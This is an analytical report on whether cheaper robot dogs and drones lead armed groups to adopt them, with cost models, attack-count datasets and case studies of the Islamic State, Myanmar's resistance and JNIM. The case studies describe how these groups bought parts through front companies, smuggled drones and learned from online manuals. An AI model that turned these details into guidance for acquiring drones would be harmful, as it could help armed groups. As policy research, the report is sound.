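The group adopts robots if they pass two tests:

- **Budget:** C is no greater than B, the amount the group can spare.
- **Usefulness:** V − C is greater than V′ − C′. Here V is what the robots' work is worth to the group in dollars, while V′ and C′ are the value and cost of its next-best option, which might be a drone, a van or doing nothing.

Cronin's argument is mostly about technologies with low P and T. Horowitz adds that T and S can be large even when P is tiny. Gilli and Gilli emphasise S and, in their dispute with Horowitz, the usefulness test.

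A fall in robot prices reduces the total cost in proportion to the robots' share of it. Halving the price cuts the total by 45 percent if robots make up 90 percent of it, but by only 10 percent if they make up 20 percent.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The price of a robot falls from $4,000 to $2,000, and there are 100 would-be users of each kind.

| Would-be user | Robots bought in a year | Training and support | Total cost before | Total cost after | Users who can pay, before and after |
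|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | $500 | $4,500 | $2,500 | 10, then 35 |
| Armed group new to robots | 20 | $320,000 | $400,000 | $360,000 | 40, then 43 |
| Armed group with trained crews | 400 | $200,000 | $1.8 million | $1 million | 5, then 15 |

The lower price more than triples the number of individuals who can afford a robot. It hardly helps inexperienced armed groups, which spend most of their money on learning to use the machines. Groups with trained crews benefit a lot, because they have already paid for most of the learning and use up many robots.

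These results depend on how much money people have and on what robots cost. If all 100 individuals had $10,000 to spend, the price cut would not let any more of them buy a robot.

So far the table covers only the budget test. Suppose a drone would do the individual's job equally well for $1,500 in total. None of the 100 would then choose a robot at either price, or at any price unless the robot itself cost less than $1,000.

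Suppose instead that the robot's work is worth $2,000 more to them than the drone's, perhaps because it can carry a heavier load. They would choose the robot once its total cost fell below $3,500. At $4,500 nobody adopts it, and at $2,500 all 35 who can afford it do. Falling prices can therefore appear to have no effect for years and then have a large one, if buyers had only slightly preferred an alternative.

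The model overstates how easily a group can get training, because it assumes that money is enough. Horowitz argues that military capacity is hard to convert from one use to another in the short or medium term. A group might have $320,000 for training and still need two years and an expert willing to help.

### Affordable once, affordable to lose, affordable in numbers

A price threshold is a price below which a new group of buyers can afford a capability, or can afford to lose the machine while using it. Falling robot prices cross several of these thresholds at different times.

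A robot is "affordable once" when a buyer can pay for one robot and learn to operate it. This threshold matters most to lone attackers. Many people in rich countries have enough savings to buy a Go2, but very few could buy a Spot.

An owner can afford to lose a robot if they can replace it and continue what they were using it for. This matters most to criminal organisations and smaller armed groups, which can buy one expensive machine but can't keep replacing it. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, place drones on a scale from "attritable", meaning cheap and easy to replace, to "exquisite", meaning expensive and painful to lose. A drone's position depends on its unit cost, how quickly its owner can replace it and how much the mission relies on it.

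A group with $50,000 a year for hardware, another invented figure, could buy 35 Go2s but no Spots. A $1,400 robot costs $28 a trip if it survives 50 trips on average, and $280 a trip if it survives five. For a smuggler, the cargo may be worth far more than the robot. In that case, halving the robot's price would do little to reduce the loss when a robot disappears with its cargo, and a more reliable robot would be a better buy than a cheaper one.

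A robot is affordable in numbers when a group can keep dozens or hundreds in use at once. Only the larger armed groups and the richest cartels are likely to manage this. Running 200 remotely controlled robots at once takes about 200 operators, whose wages and training can easily cost more than the machines. Greater autonomy would reduce the number of operators, so hardware would make up a larger share of the total cost and each further price cut would have more effect.

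Supply also limits large purchases. An order for 500 robots would have equalled about 2 percent of Unitree's quadruped sales in 2025, and a seller is likely to notice such a large customer.

### When the other side gets better robots too

Lower robot prices help both would-be misusers and the armies, police forces and security companies that also buy robots.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled this for the training of AI systems. They write the performance p that a developer gets from an investment i as

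p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips improve, a dollar buys more computing operations, and as algorithms improve, each operation yields more performance. Pilz and colleagues identify two effects. The investment needed for a given level of performance falls, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and everyone gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then the biggest developers had moved on to much better systems.

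In their worked example, a large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually an individual. The large investor stays ahead unless performance hits a ceiling. For instance, a voice-controlled device that responds to only a few commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words, so smaller developers can catch up with the leader.

Robots probably have many ceilings like this. Being able to do backflips doesn't make a robot better at carrying a 5 kg parcel along a pavement, so a government's expensive machine has little advantage over a cheap one for that job. But in a direct contest, such as one robot trying to catch another, even a small lead in speed or battery life could decide the result.

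The basic model assumes that each developer can use only the systems it has trained itself. This fits robots badly, because Unitree sells the same Go2 to anyone who pays. Pilz and colleagues recognise a similar exception for AI, because a company that releases a model's parameters lets others skip the cost of training. A group with little money can therefore get the results of someone else's large investment all at once.

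Whether wider access makes attacks more successful is a separate question. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investment in the same proportion. In several kinds of conflict, they expect the increase to favour the attacker at first and the defender as investment grows further.

Their example of a wall shows why. A wall along half of a border does little, because attackers go round it, so extending it along the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective. When both sides have few resources, an attacker can find gaps in the defense, but these disappear once the defender has enough to cover every point.

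Their model of software flaws gives the same pattern in numbers. A system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender independently finds and fixes D. The number the attacker can still exploit is, on average,

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

as long as A and D are no greater than N. Take a system with 10 flaws and two sides that make equal efforts. If each finds two, the attacker has 1.6 usable flaws on average. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. At eight the number is back to 1.6, and at 10 it is zero.

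Missiles behave differently because a defender can never cover the whole sky. If a defender fires one interceptor at every missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting, 20 out of 100 missiles get through, and 200 out of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe think, though they are far from sure, that large drone swarms could eventually favour the defender, because defending drones can hover and take on several attackers in turn.

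Ground robots were not among their cases. Legged robots travel on the ground, however, and buildings have a limited number of entrances, so guards could plausibly cover every way into an airport or a power station. More robots on both sides should therefore eventually help the defenders of such sites. Defenders can't cover every street in a city, so attackers could keep the advantage there for much longer.

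The cost of stopping each machine matters too. Horowitz and Kahn compare a Patriot interceptor, which costs about $4 million, with the $35,000 drone it shoots down. Defenders are better placed against robot dogs, because a locked door costs less than a Go2.

### Predictions for a $1,400 robot dog

Cronin makes the boldest prediction, that violent groups should take up robots like the Go2 because it is cheap and openly sold, and language models are making robots easier to instruct. They have not done so in more than three years, but this is only weak evidence against her theory. Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, and one of the best-known early attacks with it, the bombing of the Winter Palace in St Petersburg, came 13 years later, in 1880. There would be strong evidence against her theory if robot dogs became easy to use and stayed on open sale at this price for another ten years, and groups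 that fly drones every week still did not take them up.

On Horowitz's theory, $1,400 is too little to stop an organised group, so adoption should depend on how much the group has to change. Groups that already have drone crews would have to change fairly little, because their members are used to cameras, batteries and remote control. These groups, and groups with ties to them, should adopt the robots first. It would count against the theory if the first users were mostly groups with neither drone experience nor useful contacts, or if a cut from $1,400 to $700 led many groups to adopt that could easily have paid the old price.

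His theory doesn't fully explain the record so far. If robot dogs are affordable and drone crews could adapt to them, hundreds of groups should be able to use them already. Most likely, these groups have no good reason to, which is the explanation Gilli and Gilli gave in the earlier dispute. A drone is faster, and fences and stairs don't slow it down.

This makes the usefulness test the best account of the past three years, but that is weak support, because any theory that predicted no adoption would also fit. Places where drones work badly, such as tunnels and the insides of buildings, offer a fairer test. If robots became clearly better than drones there and capable groups still did not use them, incentives would not explain why. Adoption by groups whose drones already did the job better would also count against the usefulness test, and could happen if a group wanted robots mainly for publicity.

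Gilli and Gilli's argument about supporting systems leads to a narrower prediction. A robot dog works out of the box, so almost anyone should be able to use one in isolated cases, but sustained use should remain rare among groups without repair workshops and trained operators. If a group with neither kept its robots working usefully for months, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

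Pilz and colleagues' model, applied to robots, implies that governments and large companies will have the best machines first and others will get similar ones later. The Salvadoran army's robot dogs in Haiti fit this order. The model would not fit a case in which an armed group did something new with a legged robot before any government or company could. It also would not fit a long period in which cheap robots improved while expensive ones did not, unless the expensive ones had reached a performance limit.

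Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory is about the results of attacks, so the absence of robot attacks is not evidence for or against it. If both sides used many robots and attackers did better and better even at small, well-guarded sites, the theory would be wrong about those sites, or at least about how soon defenders can cover them.

The Go2's list price has barely moved since 2023, so the effect of price can't yet be separated from everything else. A better test would be if the price of a robot that carries 20 kg fell from tens of thousands of dollars to $3,000 within a few years. Cronin would expect armed groups and individuals to start using it. Horowitz would expect that mainly of groups with the right crews and contacts. Gilli and Gilli would first ask what it could do that a drone or a van could not.

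## Counts of drone attacks by armed groups

ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Falling drone prices are unlikely to have caused the increase, because a basic drone already cost only a few hundred dollars in 2017, when the Islamic State was flying them over Mosul, Iraq.

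A machine can therefore be cheap for years before attacks with it become common, and the same could be true of robot dogs. The record of drone attacks is the best evidence on this, but the organisations that count them report very different totals.

### How many groups have attacked with drones

Of the 469 groups in ACLED's five-year total, 58 attacked with a drone for the first time in 2025. The other 411 started earlier, which averages about 103 new groups a year over 2021 to 2024. This suggests that fewer groups are now starting, although ACLED describes the growth since 2020 as exponential. It gives no yearly figures. Late reports may raise the 2025 figure a little, because ACLED published it on 11 December. ACLED also found that non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries in 2025.

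The closest thing to a yearly series is *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*, published by the think tank Institute for Economics and Peace on its website Vision of Humanity. It reports that six non-state groups carried out at least one drone attack in 2018 and 91 did in 2023. If growth was steady, the number doubled about every 15 months. The number of states using drones rose more slowly, from 16 to 40.

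Other researchers count far fewer groups. Chávez and Swed's *Off the Shelf* (2020) found 40 groups in their dataset of drone incidents. *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, a 2024 brief from the Danish Institute for International Studies, counted just over 65 known to have drones. ISS's *Drones a propaganda tool for Africa's armed groups* counted 57 that use them for any purpose, including filming.

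Some of these numbers contradict each other. DIIS knew of fewer armed groups with drones in 2024 than the Institute for Economics and Peace counted using them in attacks in 2023. The researchers must have worked from different lists of groups.

Myanmar probably explains part of the gap. Many small rebel groups there fly cheap drones against the army. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) attributes most of the Myanmar attacks in its dataset to the People's Defence Force, treating a large collection of local units as one organisation. Counting those units separately gives a much higher number of groups for the same war.

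### Attacks in Latin America and the Sahel

Counts of attacks in particular places show when drone use began to rise quickly. The table's figures for JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate that fights mainly in Mali and Burkina Faso, come from *Jihadist groups pose a growing and expanding threat in Africa* (Adah, 2026).

| Series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, counted by ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
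| Colombia, counted by the defence ministry | 0 | 61 | 333 |
| JNIM, counted by ACLED | 1 | fewer than 10 | about 80 |

Drone attacks in Colombia increased mostly because they spread to new places. ACLED recorded drone use in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025, while attacks per affected municipality rose only from about 3.2 to 3.6. By 2025 almost all the major armed groups were thought to have armed drones.

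ACLED recorded about 670 armed-drone events across Latin America from 2018 to 21 August 2026, more than 72 percent of them after the start of 2025, according to Amaya in *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*. That is about two a month through 2024 and 24 a month since.

Some of the recent events may be government strikes. Amaya cites a Human Rights Watch count of 141 drone operations by Haitian security forces between March 2025 and January 2026. Even if ACLED's total includes all 141, about 17 events a month remain, nearly eight times the earlier rate.

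Mexico's gangs began using armed drones earlier than most in the region. ACLED first recorded this in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, attributed 221 armed drone incidents between 2021 and 2025 to Mexican cartels and other criminal groups.

JNIM has carried out far more drone attacks than most other jihadist groups in Africa. The Islamic State's West African branch had carried out at least 10 by early 2026, according to Channel Africa. The Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate in the Congo, have surveillance drones but have not adopted armed ones on a significant scale. Adah says drones are still a fairly small part of what JNIM and its main rival do.

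Haugstvedt's worldwide dataset goes back further. It contains 1,122 attacks by non-state groups from 2006 to 2023, and all but 13 of them took place after 2016. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, lists his yearly totals:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 252 | 35 | 129 | 105 | 206 | 116 | 265 |

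The counts vary widely from year to year because a few wars account for most of the attacks. The Islamic State carried out nearly all the attacks in 2017 while defending Mosul and Raqqa, and Hamas, Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and militias tied to Iran carried out most of those in 2023.

### Why the totals differ

An "attack" can mean one drone, one raid or one day of raids. ACLED (2026) records all strikes by the same actors in the same place on the same day as a single event. Four strikes by one group in a day therefore count as one event if they hit the same place, but as four if they hit four different places. The count also depends on how ACLED defines a place, because it treats some cities as one location and divides others into neighbourhoods.

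ACLED also files each event under the most serious kind of violence involved. If gunmen storm a base while a drone drops explosives on it, ACLED records a battle and mentions the drone only in the event's notes. It puts intercepted attacks in another category. Anyone who searches only for "air/drone strike" will miss both, and the omission is worst for groups like JNIM that combine drones with ground assaults.

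These rules probably explain much of the difference in Colombia, where the defence ministry counted 2.2 times as many attacks as ACLED in 2025. The ministry also learns of attacks that never reach the press, because soldiers and police officers report to it directly. A high count may help it when it asks for money to defend against drones. Diálogo Américas' *The Rise of Drones in the Fight Against Organized Crime* gives a third figure for the same year of more than 350 attacks, with 15 people killed and 170 wounded.

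Researchers at Uppsala University use a much narrower definition, set out in *UCDP Drones in GED Codebook* (Pettersson, 2022). They count only deadly events that belong to a conflict or a campaign against civilians that has killed at least 25 people in a year. If 350 attacks in Colombia killed 15 people, at most 15 of the attacks were deadly, so Uppsala's method would leave out at least 95 percent of the 350.

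Haugstvedt includes attacks that killed nobody and attacks that defenders stopped, which make up 37 percent of his total. However, he counts an attack only if he can verify details such as the date, place and target. He found his cases through news alerts, existing databases, a live conflict map and weekly searches. He left out many attacks that Mexican officials had announced without details, which left 22 for Mexico up to 2023.

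Haugstvedt's method appears to miss many attacks, even in wars that journalists followed closely. Chávez and Swed cite an estimate that the Islamic State carried out 60 to 100 armed drone attacks a month at its peak in spring 2017. At that rate, the group alone would have reached Haugstvedt's worldwide total for the year, 252, in two and a half to four months.

Myanmar shows how much this can distort the regional picture. Haugstvedt places 91.3 percent of attacks in the Middle East and North Africa and only 27 attacks in Myanmar. Horsey and colleagues give a similar percentage, but Horsey also calls Myanmar the most active drone war after Ukraine. Both could be true only if Myanmar's army flew nearly all the drones, which is unlikely because Horsey credits drones with much of the rebels' success. The 90 percent figure is most likely either out of date or a measure of where attacks are easiest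 to verify.

ACLED's numbers for JNIM vary. Early in 2026 it had documented at least 69 JNIM drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023. In March The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reported more than 100 cases of JNIM "drone violence" over three years, and Adah's yearly figures from May add up to about 90. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents across Africa in 2025, fewer than ACLED counts for JNIM alone. Some of these totals may leave out surveillance flights or drones used in battles. Of the 16 drone incidents ACLED had recorded for the Islamic State's West African branch by March, only ten were attacks.

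Press attention could also create a false trend if reporters now mention drones they would have ignored in 2019. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in Colombia, because the defence ministry's count doesn't depend on the press and rose faster than ACLED's.

Drone use looks more widespread if we count groups rather than attacks. The Houthis and the Islamic State carried out 61 percent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's dataset, while many groups appear only once or twice. Groups with ties to Iran account for 54 percent of the attacks. Some of them fly military drones that Iran designed, so we can learn little about their attacks from the retail price of camera drones.

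### What drones have cost

Hobby drones have been cheap for most of the period. Chávez and Swed put their price at a few hundred dollars in 2020, and that of professional models at thousands to tens of thousands. The hobby drones flown over Mosul in 2017 cost about the same as those in 2020. The Islamic State's favourite was the Phantom, a popular model from the Chinese company DJI.

Performance has changed much more than price. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use* compares 22 DJI models sold between 2013 and 2024. The first Phantom, in 2013, could fly about 1 km from its operator before losing the signal, and two models from 2023 could fly 20 km. Maximum flight time rose by about 1.4 minutes a year. Many of the 22 still sell for less than $1,000. The article also asserts that hobby drones keep getting cheaper, but its dataset covers performance, not price.

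The latest drones to come into use are small racing-type models, which the operator steers using live video from a front camera. Armies in Ukraine use them in huge numbers, and Myanmar's rebels fly them too. Little is known about what armed groups pay for their drones. ACLED records the type of drone only when its sources report it, so researchers can't match attacks to prices.

### From first sale to regular attacks

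In *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, Chávez and Swed date the arrival of cheap, capable drones to about 2013. Before then, drones were largely limited to groups with unusual resources, such as Hezbollah, which had Iran's help and launched armed drones at Israel in 2006.

In the next table, regular use means at least 30 recorded attacks in a year. The cut-off is arbitrary, but moving it to 20 or 35 would not change any of the dates.

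| User | First scouting or filming | First attack | First year of regular attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in Iraq and Syria | 2013 | about 2015 | 2017 at the latest |
| Colombian armed groups | early 2010s | uncertain, perhaps before 2017 | 2024 |
| JNIM | unclear | 2023 | 2025 |
| Islamic State's West African branch | 2020 | December 2024 | not by early 2026 |

The fastest group started scouting with commercial drones in the year the drones became widely available and attacked with them about two years later. Smugglers were nearly as quick, with records from 2014 of drones carrying contraband to Latin American prisons. Most groups took far longer. JNIM's first reported attack came ten years after 2013, and the West African branch's almost twelve years after.

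The Islamic State and JNIM each took about two years to go from a first attack to regular attacks. This figure makes drones look easier to adopt than they are, because it leaves out groups that tried a drone once and gave up. Colombia may be a much slower case. An expert quoted by Diálogo Américas says the FARC, then the country's largest guerrilla army, adapted some drones to drop explosives before its 2016 peace deal. If so, regular attacks began at least eight years later.

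Armed groups around the world began using drones widely between five and ten years after 2013, judging by the number of groups that attacked with them, which rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023.

Armed groups' use of robot dogs already lags behind the fastest adoption of drones. The Go2 went on sale in July 2023, and the same length of time after 2013, the Islamic State was both scouting and attacking with drones. Use of robot dogs does not lag behind drone adoption by JNIM or the Islamic State's West African branch, which had no recorded drone use at that stage.

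### Price, Ukraine, know-how and new wars

The early spread of drones among armed groups is consistent with an effect of price. Groups without a state sponsor began to use drones once capable models cost a few hundred dollars and needed little training. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* similarly links the speed of criminal adoption in Latin America to drones becoming cheaper and more efficient. But drones became cheaper, better and easier to use together, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

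Recorded attacks fell by 86 percent between 2017 and 2018, after the Islamic State had lost Mosul and Raqqa. Drones had not become more expensive, so price does not explain the drop well.

The war in Ukraine is a popular explanation for the recent surge. Amaya quotes Paddy Ginn of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, who thinks criminal groups are learning tactics from the war but not necessarily importing its hardware. *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026), a Reuters story published in Daily Sabah, applies the same idea to Africa. The increases in Colombia and the Sahel came two to three years after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a plausible delay for groups that had to copy methods and find equipment.

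However, the spread began before the invasion. Davies, Pettersson and Öberg (2022), in *Organized violence 1989–2021 and drone warfare*, found that drone use had spread to significantly more actors since 2019, although their count includes governments. Haugstvedt's total fell in 2022, and the rise in 2023 came mainly from the Middle East. The copying of methods from Ukraine also looks incomplete. The experts Amaya consulted agreed in September 2026 that nobody had reported organised crime in Latin America using drones that crash into their targets, the method most closely associated with Ukraine. War on the Rocks describes Mexican cartels as learning from Ukraine but traces Colombia's underwater smuggling drones to local criminal practice.

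*On the Horizon*, another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that terrorist drone use advances in bursts. The first burst it describes ran from 2014 to 2018, when the Islamic State showed what commercial drones could do. A plateau followed from 2018 to 2024, and the article predicts that Ukraine will set off the next burst. The plateau is hard to reconcile with a fifteenfold rise in the number of attacking groups between 2018 and 2023, unless it refers to methods, with many more groups doing roughly what the Islamic State had already done.

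New or worsening wars explain several of the jumps more directly. Myanmar's rebels took up drones after the army seized power in 2021. Much of the increase in 2023 came from the war between Israel and Hamas and the Houthi attacks on ships that followed. In Mexico, many of the reports come from Sinaloa, where factions of one cartel are fighting each other. A group at war has targets and a strong reason to try new weapons, and low prices let it do so quickly.

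Know-how is the explanation for drone adoption with the best statistical support. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed studied which characteristics went with having a drone programme among 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019. Links to other armed groups were the strongest predictor, which agrees with Horowitz's finding that groups learned suicide bombing from one another. Groups were also more likely to adopt drones if they had Iranian sponsorship, attacked more intensively, or traded in drugs.

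The result doesn't prove that contacts cause adoption, since capable groups may be more likely both to gain allies and to acquire drones. It also doesn't show how much price matters, because all 998 groups faced roughly the same world price in any given year. Comparing different years would introduce price differences, but drones were also improving and wars were starting over the same period. Isolating the effect of price would require places where the same drone cost very different amounts at the same time, for instance because one country taxed imports heavily and its neighbour didn't.

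## Case studies of how armed groups obtained and mastered drones

Armed groups in Myanmar paid about $3,000 for a farm drone, a common type there, in 2023 and about $6,250 in 2025, according to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025). They carried out fewer drone attacks as the price rose, but Myanmar's army was also jamming many more drones by then, so the decline may have had little to do with price.

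The histories of particular groups help separate the effect of price on drone use from the effects of supply, skill and need. The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the resistance groups in Myanmar and JNIM in the Sahel all used drones successfully for a time, so their histories alone are poor evidence about why other groups fail or never try.

### The Islamic State

The Islamic State built some drones itself but did most of its bombing with modified hobbyist quadcopters. It obtained drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018).

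Two Bangladeshi brothers made many of the known purchases through technology companies they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they ordered drone parts and other electronics from nine firms in the United States and Canada. Investigators believe the group wanted this equipment mainly to protect itself from American drones.

Some orders should have looked odd. Several went to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that the Islamic State held. One day in March 2015, one brother placed the same order with one company 12 times, spending more than $16,000. The purchases appear to have been legal, and sellers and authorities rarely stopped them. One seller cancelled an order because of the delivery address, and Turkish authorities held back another shipment.

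A drone strike killed the younger brother in Syria in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several people linked to the companies within days. Spanish police say the older brother then rebuilt the business under a new name and kept sending drones and parts to Syria. Officers arrested him and other suspects in September 2017, after the drone campaign had peaked and collapsed.

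The Islamic State's drone specialists came from many countries. Rassler mentions a Tunisian developer and two Bangladeshi fighters, and members also asked sympathetic engineers for help over the internet. The group managed the program with extensive paperwork. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* describes 21 internal documents from Mosul, including lists of parts to buy and a standard form for pilots to fill in before and after each flight.

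Islamic State drone pilots were using mission forms in 2015 that already listed bombing as an option. The first deaths that Rassler records came in October 2016, and the campaign peaked the following spring. It followed at least a year of preparation in captured cities, where the group had factories, workshops and space to train pilots, though the rise looked sudden to the soldiers under attack.

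For a few months the drones made a difference to the fighting. General Raymond Thomas, who then led American special operations forces, recalled that 70 drones flown within 24 hours in early 2017 almost stopped the Iraqi advance. The drones killed few people. Military officials put the number of deaths at more than a dozen, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone received at least ten wounded people a day.

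In the summer of 2017, American aircraft destroyed the Islamic State's drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who reportedly ran its drone supply. Ground forces were retaking the group's cities at the same time. In September, there were only seven reported sightings of its drones. The United States had meanwhile started a $700 million programme to find defenses against small drones, while the Islamic State, according to its files, spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment.

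### How investigators trace a drone to its seller

An American terrorism trial revealed the brothers' purchases. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), an organisation that traces weapons used in wars, worked back from captured drones to the shops that sold them.

CAR's investigators examine equipment that soldiers or police have recovered and note the serial numbers. A manufacturer can often say which distributor received a unit. The distributor can then name the shop, which may have a record of the customer. Some drones also leave a record when the owner activates them online. In one case, somebody bought a drone through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated it that November, apparently in Britain, although software can disguise an internet user's location. The drone turned up soon afterwards in Tal Afar, Iraq.

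By the time Rassler wrote, CAR had traced nine Islamic State drones to seven sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. HSToday lists Singapore instead of India. None of the seven sellers was among the nine firms in the trial evidence.

The two lists share no sellers, which suggests that investigators have found only a small part of the network. If both lists were random samples from a single pool of 30 sellers, the chance of no overlap would be only 6 percent, so the real pool would probably be larger. However, the lists are not random samples, because the brothers were mostly buying parts at that stage, while CAR traced finished drones, and a group might well use different shops for each.

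The Islamic State seems to have relied on far fewer buyers than sellers. CAR concluded in a 2020 study that a small number of families on the border between Turkey and Syria did most of the buying for the group's weapons workshops, according to Modern Ghana's *Islamic State terrorists used Nazi technology to produce devastating weapons*. A researcher who worked on the study said that identifying them sooner could have disrupted supply much earlier in the war. The Jakarta Post's *IS built up arsenal after red flags ignored* (2020) reports CAR's finding that governments and suppliers had overlooked warning signs. These conclusions cover the whole weapons programme, not only drones, but they suggest that watching for unusual customers is more practical than watching every shop that sells drones.

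Tracing still misses a lot, because investigators need a drone that is intact enough to identify and access to the soldiers who captured it. Cash sales, second-hand machines and home-built drones can all leave gaps in the record of sales. Tracing also usually comes too late to stop the purchase. Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025) describes how a company on Myanmar's border with China promised in writing that European drone parts were not for military use, then diverted them to the Myanmar military within weeks of receiving them.

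Surveys of governments cover more countries in less detail. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024), which CAR helped write, asked states how armed groups obtain drones. States most often named commercial purchases, smuggling, and illegal manufacture or modification, and seldom mentioned theft or capture. Only 21 states answered, nobody checked their answers, and governments may be reluctant to admit losing their own drones. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) reports that both Al-Shabaab in Somalia and the Islamic State's West African branch have captured drones from government stocks.

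### The resistance in Myanmar

After the coup of February 2021, large numbers of people in central Myanmar wanted to fight the army but had very few guns. Many already knew how to use Chinese farm drones. In *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*, Arnold (2026) considers this experience a key reason for the new groups' quick start. The groups bought farm drones and DJI camera drones from online shops and brought them in from Thailand or China.

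Members learned from online videos and downloaded manuals, and they posted footage of their attacks on social media, which attracted donations and encouraged others to copy them. Some organisations specialised in teaching, such as Shar Htoo Waw, which ACLED describes as a hub that trains drone units and gives them materials. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly emphasises commercial parts, free information, informal knowledge-sharing networks, and improvised production.

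ACLED dates the Myanmar resistance's first reported use of drones to December 2021, ten months after the coup. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began two months later, so Ukraine cannot have been the original model. This quick adoption fits Horowitz's view that young organisations change more easily. The groups also had more reason than most to try drones, since they had no jets or helicopters to match the army's.

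Drones had their greatest effect once richer groups bought them in bulk. In late 2023, three long-established ethnic armies began an offensive called Operation 1027 after spending months buying farm drones from Chinese shops. They also drew on the newer groups' experience with drones. Arnold reports that attackers probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs from drones during the operation.

By the end of 2024, resistance groups had seized over 40 percent of Myanmar. Arnold calls drones essential to the offensive but also credits captured artillery, good coordination between the three armies and the exhaustion of government troops. Drones were a poor substitute for ordinary ammunition, which many of the newer groups never had enough of.

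Myanmar's army then copied its opponents. In 2024 it bought an initial 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China and set up a directorate for drone warfare. It also installed stronger jammers in almost all its major bases to cut the radio link between drones and their operators. At the army's request, China began restricting the flow of drones and parts across the border in November 2024.

The resulting shortage raised prices, as did inflation and a weaker currency. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* reports that the cost of a drone that resistance groups build themselves rose from $500 to $6,000, a much steeper rise than ACLED reports, and that the groups could no longer buy batteries. If batteries were unavailable, more money would not have helped a group much.

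Jamming increased the cost per flight further. A drone that costs twice as much and survives half as many flights costs four times as much per flight. One small group in the Sagaing region told ACLED that it had gone back to fighting on the ground after jammers brought down seven of its drones. Replacing seven farm drones would have cost about $21,000 at the 2023 price and $44,000 at the 2025 price. The Kachin Independence Army, which is much larger and richer, could still work around the jammers.

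By July 2025, experts and resistance fighters were saying that Myanmar's rebel groups had lost their lead in drone warfare and might be falling behind, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). Arnold partly blames the groups for continuing to use methods that had worked before and not adopting the jam-resistant drones that were then changing the war in Ukraine.

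### JNIM and its neighbours

JNIM took much longer to start attacking with drones. The UN report records that the group filmed propaganda with commercial drones in 2018. Its first known drone attack, on a militia camp in central Mali, came in September 2023.

Dass lists several DJI models among JNIM's drones. Milnes and Lyammouri (2025), in *Countering JNIM's Drone Proliferation in the Sahel*, infer from the steady pace of the group's attacks that it had a reliable supply of drones, but leave open whether it bought or captured them.

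People often attribute JNIM's progress with drones to a colonel who joined in mid-2024 from the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a rebel group in northern Mali. JNIM's drone activity later increased, and Dass thinks the colonel probably helped. His arrival doesn't explain how the programme began, though, because JNIM had been attacking with drones since September 2023. Milnes and Lyammouri add that nobody has formally verified his current role.

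An FLA spokesman said the group had acquired its own drones and spent ten months training a team. Some reports say Ukrainian military intelligence helped, but Ukraine denies supplying drones.

Outside trainers may have mattered more in Nigeria. According to a UN report that Dass cites, 13 Islamic State trainers arrived from the Middle East in late 2024, around the time of the West African branch's first armed drone attack. The branch had already been experimenting with armed drones, so the trainers probably sped up its existing work.

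Drone methods now spread quickly between armed groups in the region. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) covers 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven countries from September 2023 to July 2026. It found that a group could adopt a capability as little as two months after another group did. JNIM attacked most often but had shown no new capability for more than a year.

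Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, rather than a lack of skill, probably keeps these groups from doing more damage. If so, cheaper or more plentiful drones would lead directly to worse attacks. This is the best argument in the three cases that price matters, but it rests on their modelling rather than on records of what the groups own. JNIM's behaviour is at least consistent with it, because the group increasingly favours attacks in which the drone comes back.

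Milnes and Lyammouri also suggest that JNIM may use offline AI models to help modify its drones. The uses they describe come from other conflicts, so for JNIM this is only a guess.

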